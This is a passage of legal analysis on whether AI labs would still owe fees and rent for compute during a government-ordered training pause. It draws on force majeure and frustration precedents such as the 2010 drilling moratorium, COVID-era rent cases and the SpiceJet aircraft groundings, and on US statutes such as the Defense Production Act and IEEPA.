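This rule stops a lab from keeping its cheapest contract and using the cap to escape the expensive ones. It still seems harsh, because the cap makes it impossible to keep all three clusters training, just as the fishing company could not license five ships with three licences.

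The lab might instead cut its training equally at all three sites and ask each supplier to reduce its bill by two-thirds. US sales law has a similar rule for sellers who run short of goods, but no such rule covers compute customers. Frustration would not help either, because it cannot reduce a bill in part. The lab would need a force majeure clause that covers payment and gives relief "to the extent" that an order prevents performance. Even then, the suppliers could dispute how the lab had divided the cut.

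A lab therefore has less choice about what to idle, and a better case, if the regulator names the data centers that must stop or limits the size of each training run. A lab with a single supplier also avoids most of the problem. Anthropic is more exposed because it rents from four large suppliers and can move work between them. Under a cap, it would probably do best to idle SpaceXAI's machines and give 90 days' notice as soon as the contract allowed, which would save money without requiring proof that the cap caused a failure to perform.

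### The Gulf of Mexico in 2010

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, causing an explosion and fire on the Deepwater Horizon rig. In May the US government announced a six-month moratorium on drilling in more than 500 feet of water (Dittrick 2010, *Noble to buy Frontier Drilling for $2.16 billion*). The US Department of the Interior's *Moratorium NTL* relied on a rule that lets officials suspend activities that threaten serious, immediate harm. The moratorium is probably the closest precedent for an AI pause, because the government temporarily stopped deepwater drilling across the industry for safety reasons, and oil companies had to decide whether to keep paying for rigs that still worked.

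Anadarko had hired the rig Amos Runner from the drilling contractor Noble for about $440,000 a day until March 2011. It told Noble that the moratorium was force majeure. Noble answered that the rig was ready to drill, and that Anadarko could use it for work the moratorium still allowed or send it to its fields abroad. A compute supplier could similarly argue that a lab could still use its compute to serve customers. It would be harder to argue that the lab could send the compute abroad, because a data center can't be moved as easily as a rig.

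Anadarko ended the contract on June 13 and asked a federal court to approve the termination (Vanderford 2010, *Anadarko Says Drill Freeze Should End Rig Contract*). Noble put its lost revenue at $117 million. If Anadarko was right about force majeure, Noble could probably expect no more than about $13 million, because its contracts generally provided 80% to 100% of the day rate for 15 to 30 days and then let either side end the contract. The companies settled in May 2012 (Hawkins 2012, *Anadarko, Noble Settle $100M Post-Spill Rig Contract Fight*), so the dispute gives labs no final judgment to rely on.

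The order changed while the companies argued. A federal judge blocked the moratorium on June 22, 25 days after it began and nine days after Anadarko left. The government then issued new suspensions based on the type of drilling equipment instead of water depth, as the US Department of the Interior explains in *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling*. The first order did not last long enough for a lab to use a 30-day termination right like OpenAI's. If a court blocked a ban based on computing power and the government replaced it with a different limit, the supplier could argue that the 30 days had to start again.

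Shell, which had also hired rigs from Noble Corporation, reached an agreement instead. Noble let Shell suspend its contracts during the restrictions and pay a reduced rate meant to cover the crews and some operating costs (Noble Corporation, 2010). Shell then had to make up the suspended time at the end of the contract at the original price. Noble Energy, a separate company from Noble Corporation, negotiated a standby rate of $145,000 a day for six months, followed by good-faith talks on a new contract at a lower price (NS Energy, 2010). The other figures come from Noble Corporation's *Fleet Status Report* (2010).

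| Rig and customer | Full day rate | Rate during the halt | Share of full rate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danny Adkins, Shell | About $447,000 | About $69,000 | 15% | Longer term at the original rate |
| Jim Thompson, Shell | About $505,000 | About $47,000 | 9% | Longer term |
| Clyde Boudreaux, Noble Energy | About $605,000 | $145,000 | 24% | Talks on a new contract at $397,500 |
| Amos Runner, Anadarko | About $440,000 | Nothing after termination | 0% | Lawsuit, settled in 2012 |

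Noble insisted that the moratorium was not force majeure, but it cut Shell's bills by 85% or more for commercial reasons. A Noble spokesman said the aim was to let oil companies keep rigs under contract, according to Shanghai Daily's *Noble inks deals with Shell and Frontier*. On the same day, Noble announced new and extended contracts with Shell that it expected to bring in about $4.0 billion. A lab that plans to buy much more computing power could similarly offer its supplier future orders in return for lower bills during a pause.

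At Shell's rates, the lab in the invented contract would pay between $112 million and $185 million during a one-year ban, instead of $1.2 billion. It would still owe the $4.2 billion for 42 months of use, but would pay it a year later. Both sides might find that less attractive than Shell and Noble did, since the lab would be paying the old price for aging chips and the supplier would have to keep them committed to the lab for an extra year.

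Debt is a bigger obstacle. CoreWeave spends 23% of its revenue on net interest, so if all its customers paid a standby rate of 9% or 15%, the payments would not cover that interest. Its lenders would probably insist on much more, so a standby clause for compute would need a higher rate than Shell paid.

Marathon, another oil company, ended its four-year contract for the rig Noble Jim Day on January 1, 2011, mainly because it had not accepted the rig by the December 31 deadline. It also claimed force majeure. Noble sued, saying the rig had been ready, and the case was still pending in mid-2012 (Noble Corporation, 2012). A lab whose supplier was late in delivering a cluster might likewise do better to rely on the missed deadline than on a training ban.

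Shell soon agreed to hire the same rig under a contract that priced in the risk of another halt. If Shell could not get drilling permits, it would pay $156,000 a day until the end of May 2011 and $242,000 a day in June and July, according to gCaptain's *Shell secures ‘Noble Jim Day’ for GoM operations* (2011).

### Labs that ask for a ban or stop early

Clause 27 in Tullow's contract covered only events outside a party's control that happened without its fault. A supplier might say that a lab failed that test by campaigning for a training ban. The lab could cite *Llano*, the potash case, where the court saw no collusion when a company openly helped to write a public safety rule. It could also cite *Seadrill*. Tullow privately thought it made economic sense for Ghana to delay approving the new wells, but Teare did not treat the delay as Tullow's doing, because he found that Ghana would probably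 have delayed anyway over the fault at Jubilee.

A lab could likewise argue that Congress would have passed the ban without its help. That argument would be fairly easy to make if the ban covered every lab and had many supporters, but much harder if a regulator had stopped one lab at that lab's own suggestion. A licensing system would raise the problem from the trawler case again, because a lab that applied for fewer training licences than it could have had would be responsible for some of its idle machines.

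Stopping before a ban takes effect can weaken the lab's case. Suppose the lab stops training on March 1 and the ban takes effect on June 1. It would probably owe the full $300 million for the first three months, because its own decision idled the cluster. Its case would be better if it stopped to comply early with a ban already enacted, as in *Llano*. Even after June 1, the supplier could argue that the lab had already stopped for its own reasons, so the ban changed nothing.

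If a lab stopped training in March, before the ban began, it would need records from that month showing that it stopped only because the ban was coming and that it had training runs ready to start. A public announcement that training had become too dangerous would help the supplier argue that the lab had stopped by choice. If a ban began during Anthropic's current delay in training its next model, its suppliers could argue that the model would not have been training then anyway. A voluntary pause with a fixed end date does less harm to the lab's case than an open-ended one, because after that date only the ban would be keeping the lab from training.

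## Rent during pandemic closures and aircraft groundings

AI labs increasingly lease chips and buildings directly, and Anthropic alone has signed about $321.4 billion of leases that start between 2026 and 2028. Courts have recently ruled on whether tenants still owe rent when a government order restricts their use of what they leased. In 2020, US states closed restaurants and shops to slow COVID-19, and courts disagreed about what the tenants owed. One court cut the rent by up to three quarters, another cancelled three months of it, and others made tenants pay in full. In England, an airline owed full rent for aircraft that regulators would not let it fly. A lab under a training ban would probably owe full rent too. If it leased its chips directly, it might have to pay even during an order to shut down compute, whereas OpenAI's service agreement with CoreWeave would let OpenAI stop paying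 during such an order.

### Rent for the part that still works

Hitz Restaurant Group ran a tavern in Chicago and filed for bankruptcy in February 2020. On March 16 the governor of Illinois barred restaurants from serving customers on their premises but still allowed takeout and delivery. Hitz paid no rent, and its landlord asked the bankruptcy court to enforce the lease.

The force majeure clause in Hitz Restaurant Group's lease covered "orders of government" but ruled out lack of money as an excuse, as its *Debtor's Response to Motion for Relief* (2020) records. The clause had no exception for rent, unlike those in some other commercial leases, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Bankruptcy Court Holds COVID-19 Triggers Force Majeure Clause in Lease* (2020). The court in *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020) therefore reduced the rent in proportion to the tavern's lost ability to earn revenue. The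 landlord argued that Hitz's real problem was a shortage of money and that it could have sought a government loan, but the court blamed the governor's order.

Hitz owed all of March's rent, which was due before the order, and at least 25% of the rent for April to June. According to JD Supra, neither side gave the court much help with the calculation. The court relied on Hitz's estimate that the order had made its dining room and bar, 75% of the floor space, unusable. The other 25% was the kitchen, where Hitz could still have prepared takeout meals. The court expected Hitz's share of the rent to rise as the state eased its restrictions.

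The ruling helps a lab by showing that a general force majeure clause can excuse part of the rent. But it only weakly supports any particular formula, because the 25% was a minimum based on the tenant's own figure, and the court set it at a preliminary stage of a bankruptcy case.

### What a leftover use counts for

Caffé Nero, a coffee chain, had a 15-year lease on a basement on Newbury Street, Boston. The lease allowed it to use the space for a Caffé Nero café "and for no other purpose". In March 2020 the governor of Massachusetts banned eating and drinking on restaurant premises, and the company closed the café and stopped paying rent. The landlord terminated the lease.

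In February 2021, Judge Kenneth Salinger of the Massachusetts Superior Court ruled for the tenant in *UMNV 205–207 Newbury, LLC v. Caffé Nero Americas Inc.* He held that the ban on indoor service had frustrated the purpose of the lease, and that Caffé Nero owed no rent from March 24, 2020 until the ban ended on June 22. The landlord therefore had no right to terminate the lease for unpaid rent. The Minnesota court in the gym case, by contrast, said that a temporary closure could at most have delayed the rent.

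Two clauses seemed to protect the landlord, but Salinger thought neither covered an order that left both sides able to perform but destroyed the value of the lease. The force majeure clause covered government orders but excluded "the payment of money", and he read it as dealing only with events that make performance impossible. Another clause made rent payable "in all events", which he read as stopping the tenant from withholding rent over the landlord's own breaches. He thought it would make no business sense for a tenant to accept a single permitted use and keep paying after that use became illegal.

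A month later, the clothing retailer Gap lost a similar argument in New York. It had closed two leased stores in Manhattan on March 19, 2020, the day before the state ordered non-essential businesses to shut, and stopped paying rent. In *The Gap Inc. v. Ponte Gadea New York LLC* (2021), a federal court held it liable.

Gap's lease defined force majeure to include government controls in a "national or other public emergency". The lease used the term only in a clause giving Gap extra time to fix defaults other than unpaid rent, so it did not reduce the rent. But the court treated the definition as proof that the parties had foreseen a government closure order, and New York law allows a frustration defense only for events that are "wholly unforeseeable".

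OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave has the same combination: its force majeure clause lists government restrictions but does not excuse payment. OpenAI could still plead frustration during a training ban under Salinger's reasoning, but under the reasoning in Gap's case, the clause's list of events would defeat that plea. New York law governs the agreement, so Gap's case is probably the better guide, although a federal trial court decided it and its reading of New York law does not bind the state's courts.

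The two courts also treated partial use of the premises differently. Caffé Nero reopened on June 8 for takeout and outdoor tables, but it owed no rent for the next two weeks because customers still could not sit inside. Gap used its stores for curbside pickup, online orders and storage, and the court counted these uses against it. The court also noted that Gap had reopened other Manhattan stores to shoppers, which suggested that the company had made a business decision about these two stores.

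The wording of the leases explains part of the difference. Salinger wrote that Caffé Nero might have owed its rent if the lease had allowed other lawful uses. But New York is also stricter. In *Gap, Inc. v 44-45 Broadway Leasing Co. LLC*, the state's Appellate Division rejected Gap's frustration claim because the closure orders had not "completely deprived" the company of the use of its Times Square stores. A lab still serving customers on a leased cluster could not meet that test.

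### A tenant that can afford to pay

Stone Brewing, a large California brewer, signed a 20-year lease in 2016 for a brewpub in Napa. Pandemic restrictions severely reduced the pub's profits, and the company withheld rent for four months starting in December 2020. The landlord claimed $211,273, according to North Bay Business Journal's *Stone Brewing closes Napa brewpub amid legal battle with landlord over pandemic* (2021).

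The force majeure clause in Stone Brewing's lease applied when a government act "delayed, interrupted, or prevented" either side's performance of any obligation. The clause did not exclude rent, but it only extended the time for performance by the length of the delay, so Stone Brewing would have had to pay the rent later even if it had won.

The California Court of Appeal ruled against Stone Brewing in *West Pueblo Partners v. Stone Brewing* (2023). It accepted that the closure orders were force majeure events but held that they had not stopped the company from paying rent. Stone Brewing had admitted that it had the money, and JD Supra reports that the company as a whole made a profit in two of the four months. The court held that government acts which "merely make performance unprofitable or more difficult or expensive" do not excuse a party.

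Stone Brewing argued that "delayed" and "interrupted" must mean something less than being unable to pay. Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *California Appeals Court Confirms the COVID-19 Force Majeure Event Did Not Excuse* reports that the court still required that timely payment be impossible, or impracticable because of extreme and unreasonable difficulty. Midpage's *West Pueblo Partners v. Stone* notes that the court distinguished rulings like *Hitz* because the tenants in them had no realistic ability to pay. That distinction is awkward because Hitz's lease expressly ruled out lack of money as an excuse.

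The Stone Brewing decision is a serious obstacle for a lab with large cash reserves. Anthropic had about $211 billion in cash and short-term investments after selling shares, so it would struggle to argue that a training ban had prevented it from paying rent. It also could not rely on the losses of its research division alone, because the court looked at Stone Brewing's finances as a whole, not just those of its Napa pub. A lab might lease chips through a subsidiary with little money of its own, but a careful lessor would ask the parent company to guarantee the rent.

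A lab that had run out of money might not do much better. The California court left open whether a tenant with no funds at all could be excused, but many leases rule this out. A gym in the same state had to pay more than $800,000, and *Tenant Must Pony Up Unpaid COVID-19 Rent* (Demby, 2024) explains that the lease's force majeure clause excluded "financial inability" and "lack of funds". The federal court in Gap's case likewise said that economic hardship is no excuse under New York law, even if it leads to bankruptcy.

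Cash reserves matter much less to a claim of frustration, which assumes that the tenant can still pay. Salinger did not need to decide whether Caffé Nero could afford its rent. A rich lab would therefore do better to argue that the ban made the lease worthless than that it made the rent hard to pay. Even then, the lab would not have much chance unless its lease restricted use as narrowly as Caffé Nero's did.

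### Aircraft that regulators had grounded

In 2018 SpiceJet, an Indian budget airline, leased two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft for ten years each. India's aviation regulator grounded both aircraft in early 2019 after two fatal crashes involving the same model. SpiceJet fell behind on the rent for them and for an older Boeing whose flights the pandemic had restricted. The lessors sued in England for more than $25 million.

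The leases were "dry" leases, meaning the lessor supplied only the aircraft and the airline took on the risk and cost of operating it. They also contained hell-or-high-water clauses, which made SpiceJet's duty to pay "absolute and unconditional". According to World Services Group, nothing would reduce that duty, including problems with the aircraft's "airworthiness".

In April 2021 Julia Dias, a deputy High Court judge, ruled for the lessors in *Wilmington Trust v SpiceJet* without a full trial. She was willing to assume that both sides had leased the aircraft for commercial flying, but held that a clause in the leases put the risk of a grounding on SpiceJet. According to BCLP's *Absolute Payment Obligations, Frustration & Stay of Execution* (2021), she reasoned that SpiceJet would have owed rent even if the aircraft had been destroyed, so a temporary grounding could hardly excuse it from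 paying.

A lab could therefore prove that both sides leased the chips for training, as the restaurant owner proved the purpose of his neon signs, and still owe the rent. Salinger refused to read "in all events" so broadly in Caffé Nero's lease. SpiceJet's clause was harder to escape because it named the kind of risk that had occurred. If a chip lease says that rent continues despite any law restricting use of the equipment, the lab will have almost no argument left.

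Dias suggested that such a lease might be frustrated if the grounding lasted another three years with no end in sight. She treated the existing grounding as about 10% of the lease term, although the aircraft had by then been grounded for roughly two years of the ten-year term. Three more years would have brought the total to about half the term, equivalent to 30 months of a five-year chip lease. A lab could argue for a shorter threshold because AI chips lose value faster than aircraft do, but a one-year ban would still fall well short.

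The leases also contained a no-set-off clause, which stopped SpiceJet from deducting its own claims against the lessors from the rent. The airline had an arguable claim that the MAX aircraft were defective. Clifford Chance's *Wilmington Trust SP Services (Dublin) Limited and Others vs SpiceJet Ltd* (2021) explains that the clause let the lessors obtain judgment without waiting for a trial of that claim. A lab with the same clause in its compute contract would have to pay before its own claims against the provider were tried.

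Dias delayed enforcement against SpiceJet so that the two sides could try mediation, partly because immediate payment might have bankrupted the airline and left the lessors with less. The mediation failed, and another judge, Mrs Justice Cockerill, soon ended the delay. Clifford Chance reports that she called the continued grounding "exactly the sort of impediment" that a clear contract is meant to deal with. Anthropic could not easily ask for a similar delay, because paying its rent for a year would not bankrupt it.

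In an earlier English case, the airline SalamAir stopped paying rent on three leased aircraft after Oman banned passenger flights in March 2020. SalamAir had given the lessor, LATAM, standby letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay on demand. The court refused to stop LATAM from collecting on them, according to World Services Group. If a lab had provided similar security, its lessor could collect the money before a court considered the effect of a training ban.

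SalamAir argued that it shared a commercial purpose with LATAM, citing the business plan it had shown LATAM and LATAM's requirement that it operate the aircraft from Muscat. The court thought LATAM cared about the aircraft's safety and its ability to repossess them, not about whether SalamAir flew them. A financier that buys chips and leases them to a lab could similarly argue that it cares only about protecting and recovering the chips. The lab could more easily prove that it shared a purpose with a cloud company that had designed the cluster with it.

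### Why lenders require hell-or-high-water clauses

A lessor often borrows to buy an aircraft or a cluster of chips and relies on the rent to repay the loan. It must keep repaying even if a regulator bans the equipment. If the lessee could withhold rent, the lender would bear the risk of accidents, new laws and weak demand in a business it does not run. Under a hell-or-high-water clause, the lender's main risk is that the lessee runs out of money, which the lender can judge from the lessee's accounts. *Aviation leasing* describes these clauses as protecting lessors directly and their financiers indirectly.

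The lessor may also assign its right to the rent as security. In another aircraft case, published by BAILII, Jabberjay leased an aircraft from NOK and subleased it to a third company. A week after signing the sublease, Jabberjay assigned its interest to NOK as security for its own obligations. That security would have been worth much less if the third company could have stopped paying whenever a regulator intervened.

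Chip lenders have even more reason than aircraft lenders to want such a clause. A bank that repossesses an aircraft may be able to lease it out for many more years, but chips age quickly. A bank that repossessed chips after a national training ban would also have to rent them out in a glut. It would therefore depend more heavily on the original lessee's payments.

### Leased chips and leased buildings

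A compute shutdown order would affect a lab that leases chips very differently from one that buys a cloud service. CoreWeave promises OpenAI working servers, but a chip lessor may promise little beyond possession of the equipment. If so, the lab would still owe rent on chips it could not legally switch on, as SpiceJet did on its grounded aircraft.

A lab that puts together its own data center might separately lease chips from a financier, rent the building from a landlord and pay an operator to run the machines. During a shutdown, the operator's fee might stop while the chip lease and rent continued.

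Courts in the United States do sometimes excuse equipment lessees from paying rent. Salinger cites a 2021 North Dakota case, *R & F Financial Services v. Cudd Pressure Control*, in which a company had leased modules only to house employees at a particular site. A city annexed the site, its ordinances barred that kind of housing, and the company no longer owed rent. A lab could make the same argument if its lease limited the chips to training at one data center. The argument would be much weaker if the lease let the lab use the chips to serve customers or move them elsewhere.

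Data center leases more closely resemble the shop and restaurant leases. A lease that only lets the tenant run a data center would do little to help a lab during a training ban, because the lab could still use the building to serve existing models. A shutdown order would give the lab a better case, because it would prohibit the only use the lease permits, as happened with Caffé Nero. Under New York law, however, the landlord could point out that the building still housed the lab's servers. Gap's closed stores still held its merchandise, and that counted against Gap.

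Withholding rent is also risky. Gap kept possession of its stores after the landlord terminated the lease, and the court held it liable for holdover rent, a charge for staying after a lease ends. A lab could not quickly move thousands of servers, so it might face the same charge if it withheld rent and lost in court. Paying under protest and suing for the money back would be safer, unless the lease ruled out a refund.

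### A ban that idles 60% of a cluster

Suppose the lab in the invented contract leases its $100-million-a-month cluster instead of buying a service, and a year-long training ban idles 60% of the chips. The lab uses the other 40% to serve customers.

| Result | Monthly rent | Rent for the year | Wording that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rent | $100 million | $1.2 billion | A hell-or-high-water clause, or a force majeure clause that excludes payment in a lease that allows other uses |
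| Reduced rent, as in *Hitz* | $40 million | $480 million | A force majeure clause that covers government orders and does not exclude rent |
| Full suspension, as in *Caffé Nero* | Nothing | Nothing | A lease that permits only the banned use and does not put the risk of a ban on the lab |

Full suspension of rent is very unlikely on these facts. Caffé Nero's takeout sales were a small remnant of a sit-down business, whereas this lab is earning money from two fifths of the cluster. If the lease allowed the lab to serve customers, the ban would not have removed the only permitted use; otherwise, the lab would be breaking the lease by serving them.

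The reduced rent depends on how the court measures the loss. In *Hitz*, the court's stated test was the tenant's reduced ability to earn revenue, but it estimated this from floor space. Counting chips in the same way gives a rent of $40 million a month. If the court looked at revenue instead, the lessor could argue that the ban had not reduced the lab's revenue so far, because training brings in no money until the lab releases the finished model. If the court agreed, the lab would owe the full $100 million.

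The lessor would also point out that Hitz had to pay for its kitchen because it could have used it. If half of the lab's idle chips could serve customers, 70% of the cluster would be usable and the rent would be $70 million a month, or $840 million for the year. To rebut this, the lab would need evidence that the chips were unsuitable for that work or that customers did not want the extra capacity.

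Even with wording like Hitz's, a wealthy lab might owe full rent in California, where the court in the Stone Brewing case asked whether the order had stopped the tenant from paying. To be confident of paying only $40 million, the lab would need a clause tying the rent to the share of the cluster it can lawfully use.

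## Laws that protect companies that obey the government

Two existing US laws protect companies that obey certain federal orders, but neither would be likely to excuse a lab from paying for compute during a training ban, because the ban would not stop it from paying. The lab also couldn't expect compensation from the government. A statute can override a contract, so Congress could suspend the payments in the law that creates the pause, but it would have to do so explicitly.

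### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defense calls for it. A company that does so may be late with its private orders. Section 4557 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* therefore provides that no one is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

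This would benefit a cloud company. If the government took priority for three months on the whole cluster in the invented contract, perhaps to test AI models for dangers, the lab could not recover damages from the cloud company. Whether the lab had to keep paying its fees would depend on the contract, and under terms like OpenAI's the fees would stop.

A lab that withheld payment during a training ban would need a much broader reading of the section. It could argue that the ban had cut its revenue so much that it could not pay, and that its failure to pay therefore resulted "indirectly" from compliance. The supplier would answer that it was claiming an agreed price, not damages. The supplier could also cite a federal appeals court's view that the section only restates the common law of impossibility, except where it protects people who obey invalid orders, which would leave the lab no better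 off than without the Act.

The US Department of Justice has argued for an even narrower reading, under which the section protects a company only against customers whose orders the government's work displaced or delayed. That reading would not protect a lab against its cloud company, which is a supplier and not a customer. The Department made this argument while defending the government against a claim for money, so it is one side's position and not a ruling.

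The Act also probably doesn't authorize a training ban. Its priority powers put the government's orders ahead of other customers', which is different from forbidding private work. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. A pending bill would limit these powers to declared emergencies and disasters.

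Most of the Act's powers expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews them, under the stopgap measure described in ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. Section 4557 has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so its protection could outlast the power to issue new orders.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

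The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, can both cancel a debt and block a claim for damages. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1702(a)(3), complying with a direction issued under the act is a "full acquittance and discharge" of the obligation of "the person making the same".

That last phrase is odd because people don't "make" compliance. The wording comes from an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act (reproduced by OpenJurist), where the discharge applied to a payment or transfer made as the government directed. The Supreme Court noted in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a dispute over frozen Iranian assets, that Congress drew section 1702 directly from the older law.

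So the discharge most likely protects a debtor who follows instructions about where to send the money. If a lab owed $100 million to a foreign-owned cloud company and the government told it to pay into a blocked account, the lab could pay there and owe nothing more.

A training ban would give the lab no such instruction. The discharge applies only "to the extent" of the compliance, so obeying a ban would discharge a promise to train but not a promise to pay. The next sentence of the section might help the lab slightly more, because it protects anyone from liability for things "done or omitted in good faith" in reliance on an order. But the lab would have to explain why it relied on an order about training to withhold rent.

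If the order forbade the payment itself, however, a lab that withheld the money would have an excellent defense while the order lasted. Anyone who breaks an IEEPA order risks a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be up to $200 million for each monthly payment in the invented contract. The supplier might still claim the money afterwards by arguing that the order had only postponed the debt.

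The president could rarely use IEEPA this way against an American supplier. The relevant power covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the president must explain to Congress why the threat comes substantially from abroad. A supplier's foreign investors or lenders might have such an interest. But IEEPA also exempts imports and exports of information, and a lab might argue that this exemption covers its models.

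The main US export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, appears to have no equivalent of either protection. The government used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. A lab that received a similar order would probably have to rely on its contracts and the general doctrines.

### Aircraft delayed by informal pressure

Officials often prefer requests to orders. The leading decision on whether such a request can excuse a breach of contract is *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), from the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Eastern had agreed to buy nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft for about half a billion dollars. Douglas and its successor, McDonnell Douglas, delivered 90 of them an average of 80 days late. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.6 million.

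McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War. Airliners and military aircraft had the same official priority rating, and by the end of 1965 they were competing for engines, parts and workers. The Defense Department asked for airliners to lose their rating. After the industry objected, the Department let airliners keep it as long as manufacturers informally put particular military orders first.

A senior official called this a "voluntary agreement" in a July 1966 letter. But officials told companies they would receive a formal directive if they resisted. The president of one landing gear maker testified that serving Douglas first would have been in his company's interest, but that he believed military orders had to come first.

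The trial judge had told the jury that only formal written orders could excuse the delays. The Fifth Circuit reversed the verdict and ordered a new trial, holding that "fundamentally coercive acts of Government, whatever their form" excuse a breach. It thought resisting the requests would have been futile, because the officials who made them could remove the airliners' rating or issue binding directives whenever they chose.

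The court excused McDonnell Douglas only for delays that the government's policy had caused. It did not decide that the war had caused every delay, and Eastern blamed poor management.

To rely on this ruling, a lab would have to show what would have happened if it had refused to pause. It would have good evidence if an official had threatened to put export controls on its models, because the government has already done that to Anthropic. It would have very little evidence if several labs had agreed among themselves to stop. The word "voluntary" in an announcement would not settle the matter, since the official letter in *Eastern* used the same word.

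Even then, the requested pause would only be treated like a training ban, and the lab would still owe its fees. The ruling is more useful to suppliers. OpenAI's agreement does not let CoreWeave switch off machines just because an official asks. CoreWeave could cite *Eastern* to argue that a request backed by a threat is a government action beyond its control. If a court agreed, CoreWeave would not be in breach, and OpenAI's fees would stop.

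The Fifth Circuit applied California law in *Eastern*, while New York law governs OpenAI's agreement. But the Fifth Circuit relied partly on First World War decisions by New York's highest court, so a New York judge might well accept its reasoning about informal orders.

The Fifth Circuit also held that an event named in a force majeure clause qualifies even if it was foreseeable. This would help OpenAI if CoreWeave argued that OpenAI couldn't use its 30-day termination right because the shutdown was foreseeable. CoreWeave would reply that the clause in their contract, unlike the one in *Eastern*, refers to unforeseeable events.

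Eastern had also damaged its own claim. While the planes were late, it told shareholders, the public and the government that military priorities were to blame, and it signed two more contracts after 44 planes had missed their dates. The court held that a jury could find that Eastern had never properly notified Douglas of a breach. The rule requiring this notice applies to sales of goods, but a lab that publicly blamed the government for a late cluster while ordering more machines would face similar questions about whether it had notified its supplier of a breach.

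### Suing the government for compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A lab might argue that a pause had taken its compute contract. The main obstacle to this argument is the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923).

In 1917 Omnia held a contract to buy 18,000 tons of steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company below the market price. Before Allegheny delivered any of it, the government requisitioned the company's entire plate production for 1918. It told Allegheny not to supply Omnia and threatened to take over the plant if it tried. Omnia said it had lost $990,000 and asked the government to pay.

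The Court accepted that the contract was Omnia's property but held that the government had not taken it. The government had taken steel but had never acquired Omnia's right to make Allegheny perform, so the contract had ended. Justice George Sutherland wrote that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things." He added that if Omnia were right, the government would owe money for an "appalling number" of contracts that its wartime takeovers had made impossible to perform.

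The outcome for a lab and its supplier would depend on what the government did:

| Government action | Lab's claim | Supplier's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over a cluster for its own use | Very weak if the lab bought a service, as in *Omnia*; better if it leased the machines | Strong, for the fair value of what the government took |
| Orders a cluster switched off | Very weak | Weak, unless the order destroys nearly all the value of the machines |
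| Bans large training runs | Very weak, because the lab can still use the machines | Almost none, because the lab still owes its fees |

If the government took over the invented cluster with 42 months left on the contract, the lab would presumably stop paying but lose a contract that might be valuable. Suppose the market price had risen from $100 million to $130 million a month. The supplier could claim about $130 million a month from the government, but the lab would lose a discount worth $1.26 billion over the remaining term and, under *Omnia*, get no compensation for it.

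Omnia's lawyers made the serious counterargument that compensation should depend on what the owner loses, not on what the government gains. They cited cases in which the government had to pay for destroying the usefulness of land it never occupied. They also pointed out that when a state takes a building, it must compensate the tenant as well as the landlord.

The comparison with tenants is probably a lab's best argument, because labs increasingly lease chips and buildings directly. A lease gives a lab a right to particular property, while Omnia had only Allegheny's promise to deliver steel it had not yet made. If the government seized a leased cluster, the lab could reasonably ask the government to pay the value of its lease.

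A lab would find it harder to win compensation for a ban that only restricted use. Since *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court has usually weighed the economic harm, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A lab could stress how much it had spent before anyone proposed a ban. But in 2002 the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and a claim over a one-year safety measure that left the lab free to serve customers would very likely fail the *Penn Central* test.

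Suing under a government contract would be no easier. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the government sold a man silk and then delayed shipping it because of its own freight embargo, so he missed his chance to resell at a profit. The Supreme Court held that the government was not liable as a contractor for its "public and general acts". A lab that sold AI services to the Defense Department therefore could not treat a nationwide training ban as a breach. The lab would have a better argument if the order singled it out.

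The government doesn't automatically reimburse contractors for claims by other people either. Fed Circuit Blog's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* describes a case in which the Supreme Court refused to make the government repay companies that had settled injury claims over products they made for it.

### Writing payment relief into a pause law

Congress could avoid most of these arguments by addressing compute payments in the law that creates the pause. It has addressed private contracts before. Its 1990 law on sulfur emissions limited the excuses coal buyers could use to get out of their contracts. To help labs, Congress would have to settle several points that the existing laws leave open.

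| Point to settle | What a pause law would need to provide |
|---|---|
| Payment | Fees are not due for capacity that the ban leaves idle |
| Postponed or cancelled | Whether the lab pays later, with or without interest, and whether the contract runs longer |
| Partial use | How to calculate the bill if some machines can serve customers |
| Contrary terms | Relief applies despite a hell-or-high-water clause, and the supplier cannot collect from a guarantor or bank instead |
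| Suppliers' debts | Whether the supplier's own rent and loan payments stop too |
| Informal requests | Whether a lab gets relief if it stops before receiving an order |

Small differences in the law's wording could greatly change what a lab owes. If the law suspended fees for machines that a lab could not use *for training*, the lab might pay nothing for machines it was using to serve customers. If the law suspended fees only for machines that the lab could not use *at all*, a training ban might not reduce the lab's fees.

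Suppliers would also need protection from their lenders. If the supplier in the invented contract spent 23% of its fees on interest, roughly CoreWeave's share, it would receive nothing from the lab during a one-year suspension but still owe about $276 million in interest. Congress could suspend the interest payments as well, but the lenders would then bear the loss.

### Constitutional limits

Congress has wide power to change existing contracts. *Omnia* cites a ban on free rail travel, which the Court upheld even though the ban voided an earlier contract for such travel. It also cites a cap on lawyers' fees that ended an existing fee agreement. Courts would probably uphold a federal law suspending compute payments if it served a clear public purpose and treated suppliers reasonably.

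Suppliers would have a stronger objection if the law made them keep machines reserved for the lab without being paid. In *Omnia*, the contract ended and neither side owed the other anything. A law that freed only the lab would look more like taking the supplier's property and giving it to the lab. Congress could weaken that objection by letting suppliers rent the idle machines to other customers, or by requiring labs to pay part of the fee.

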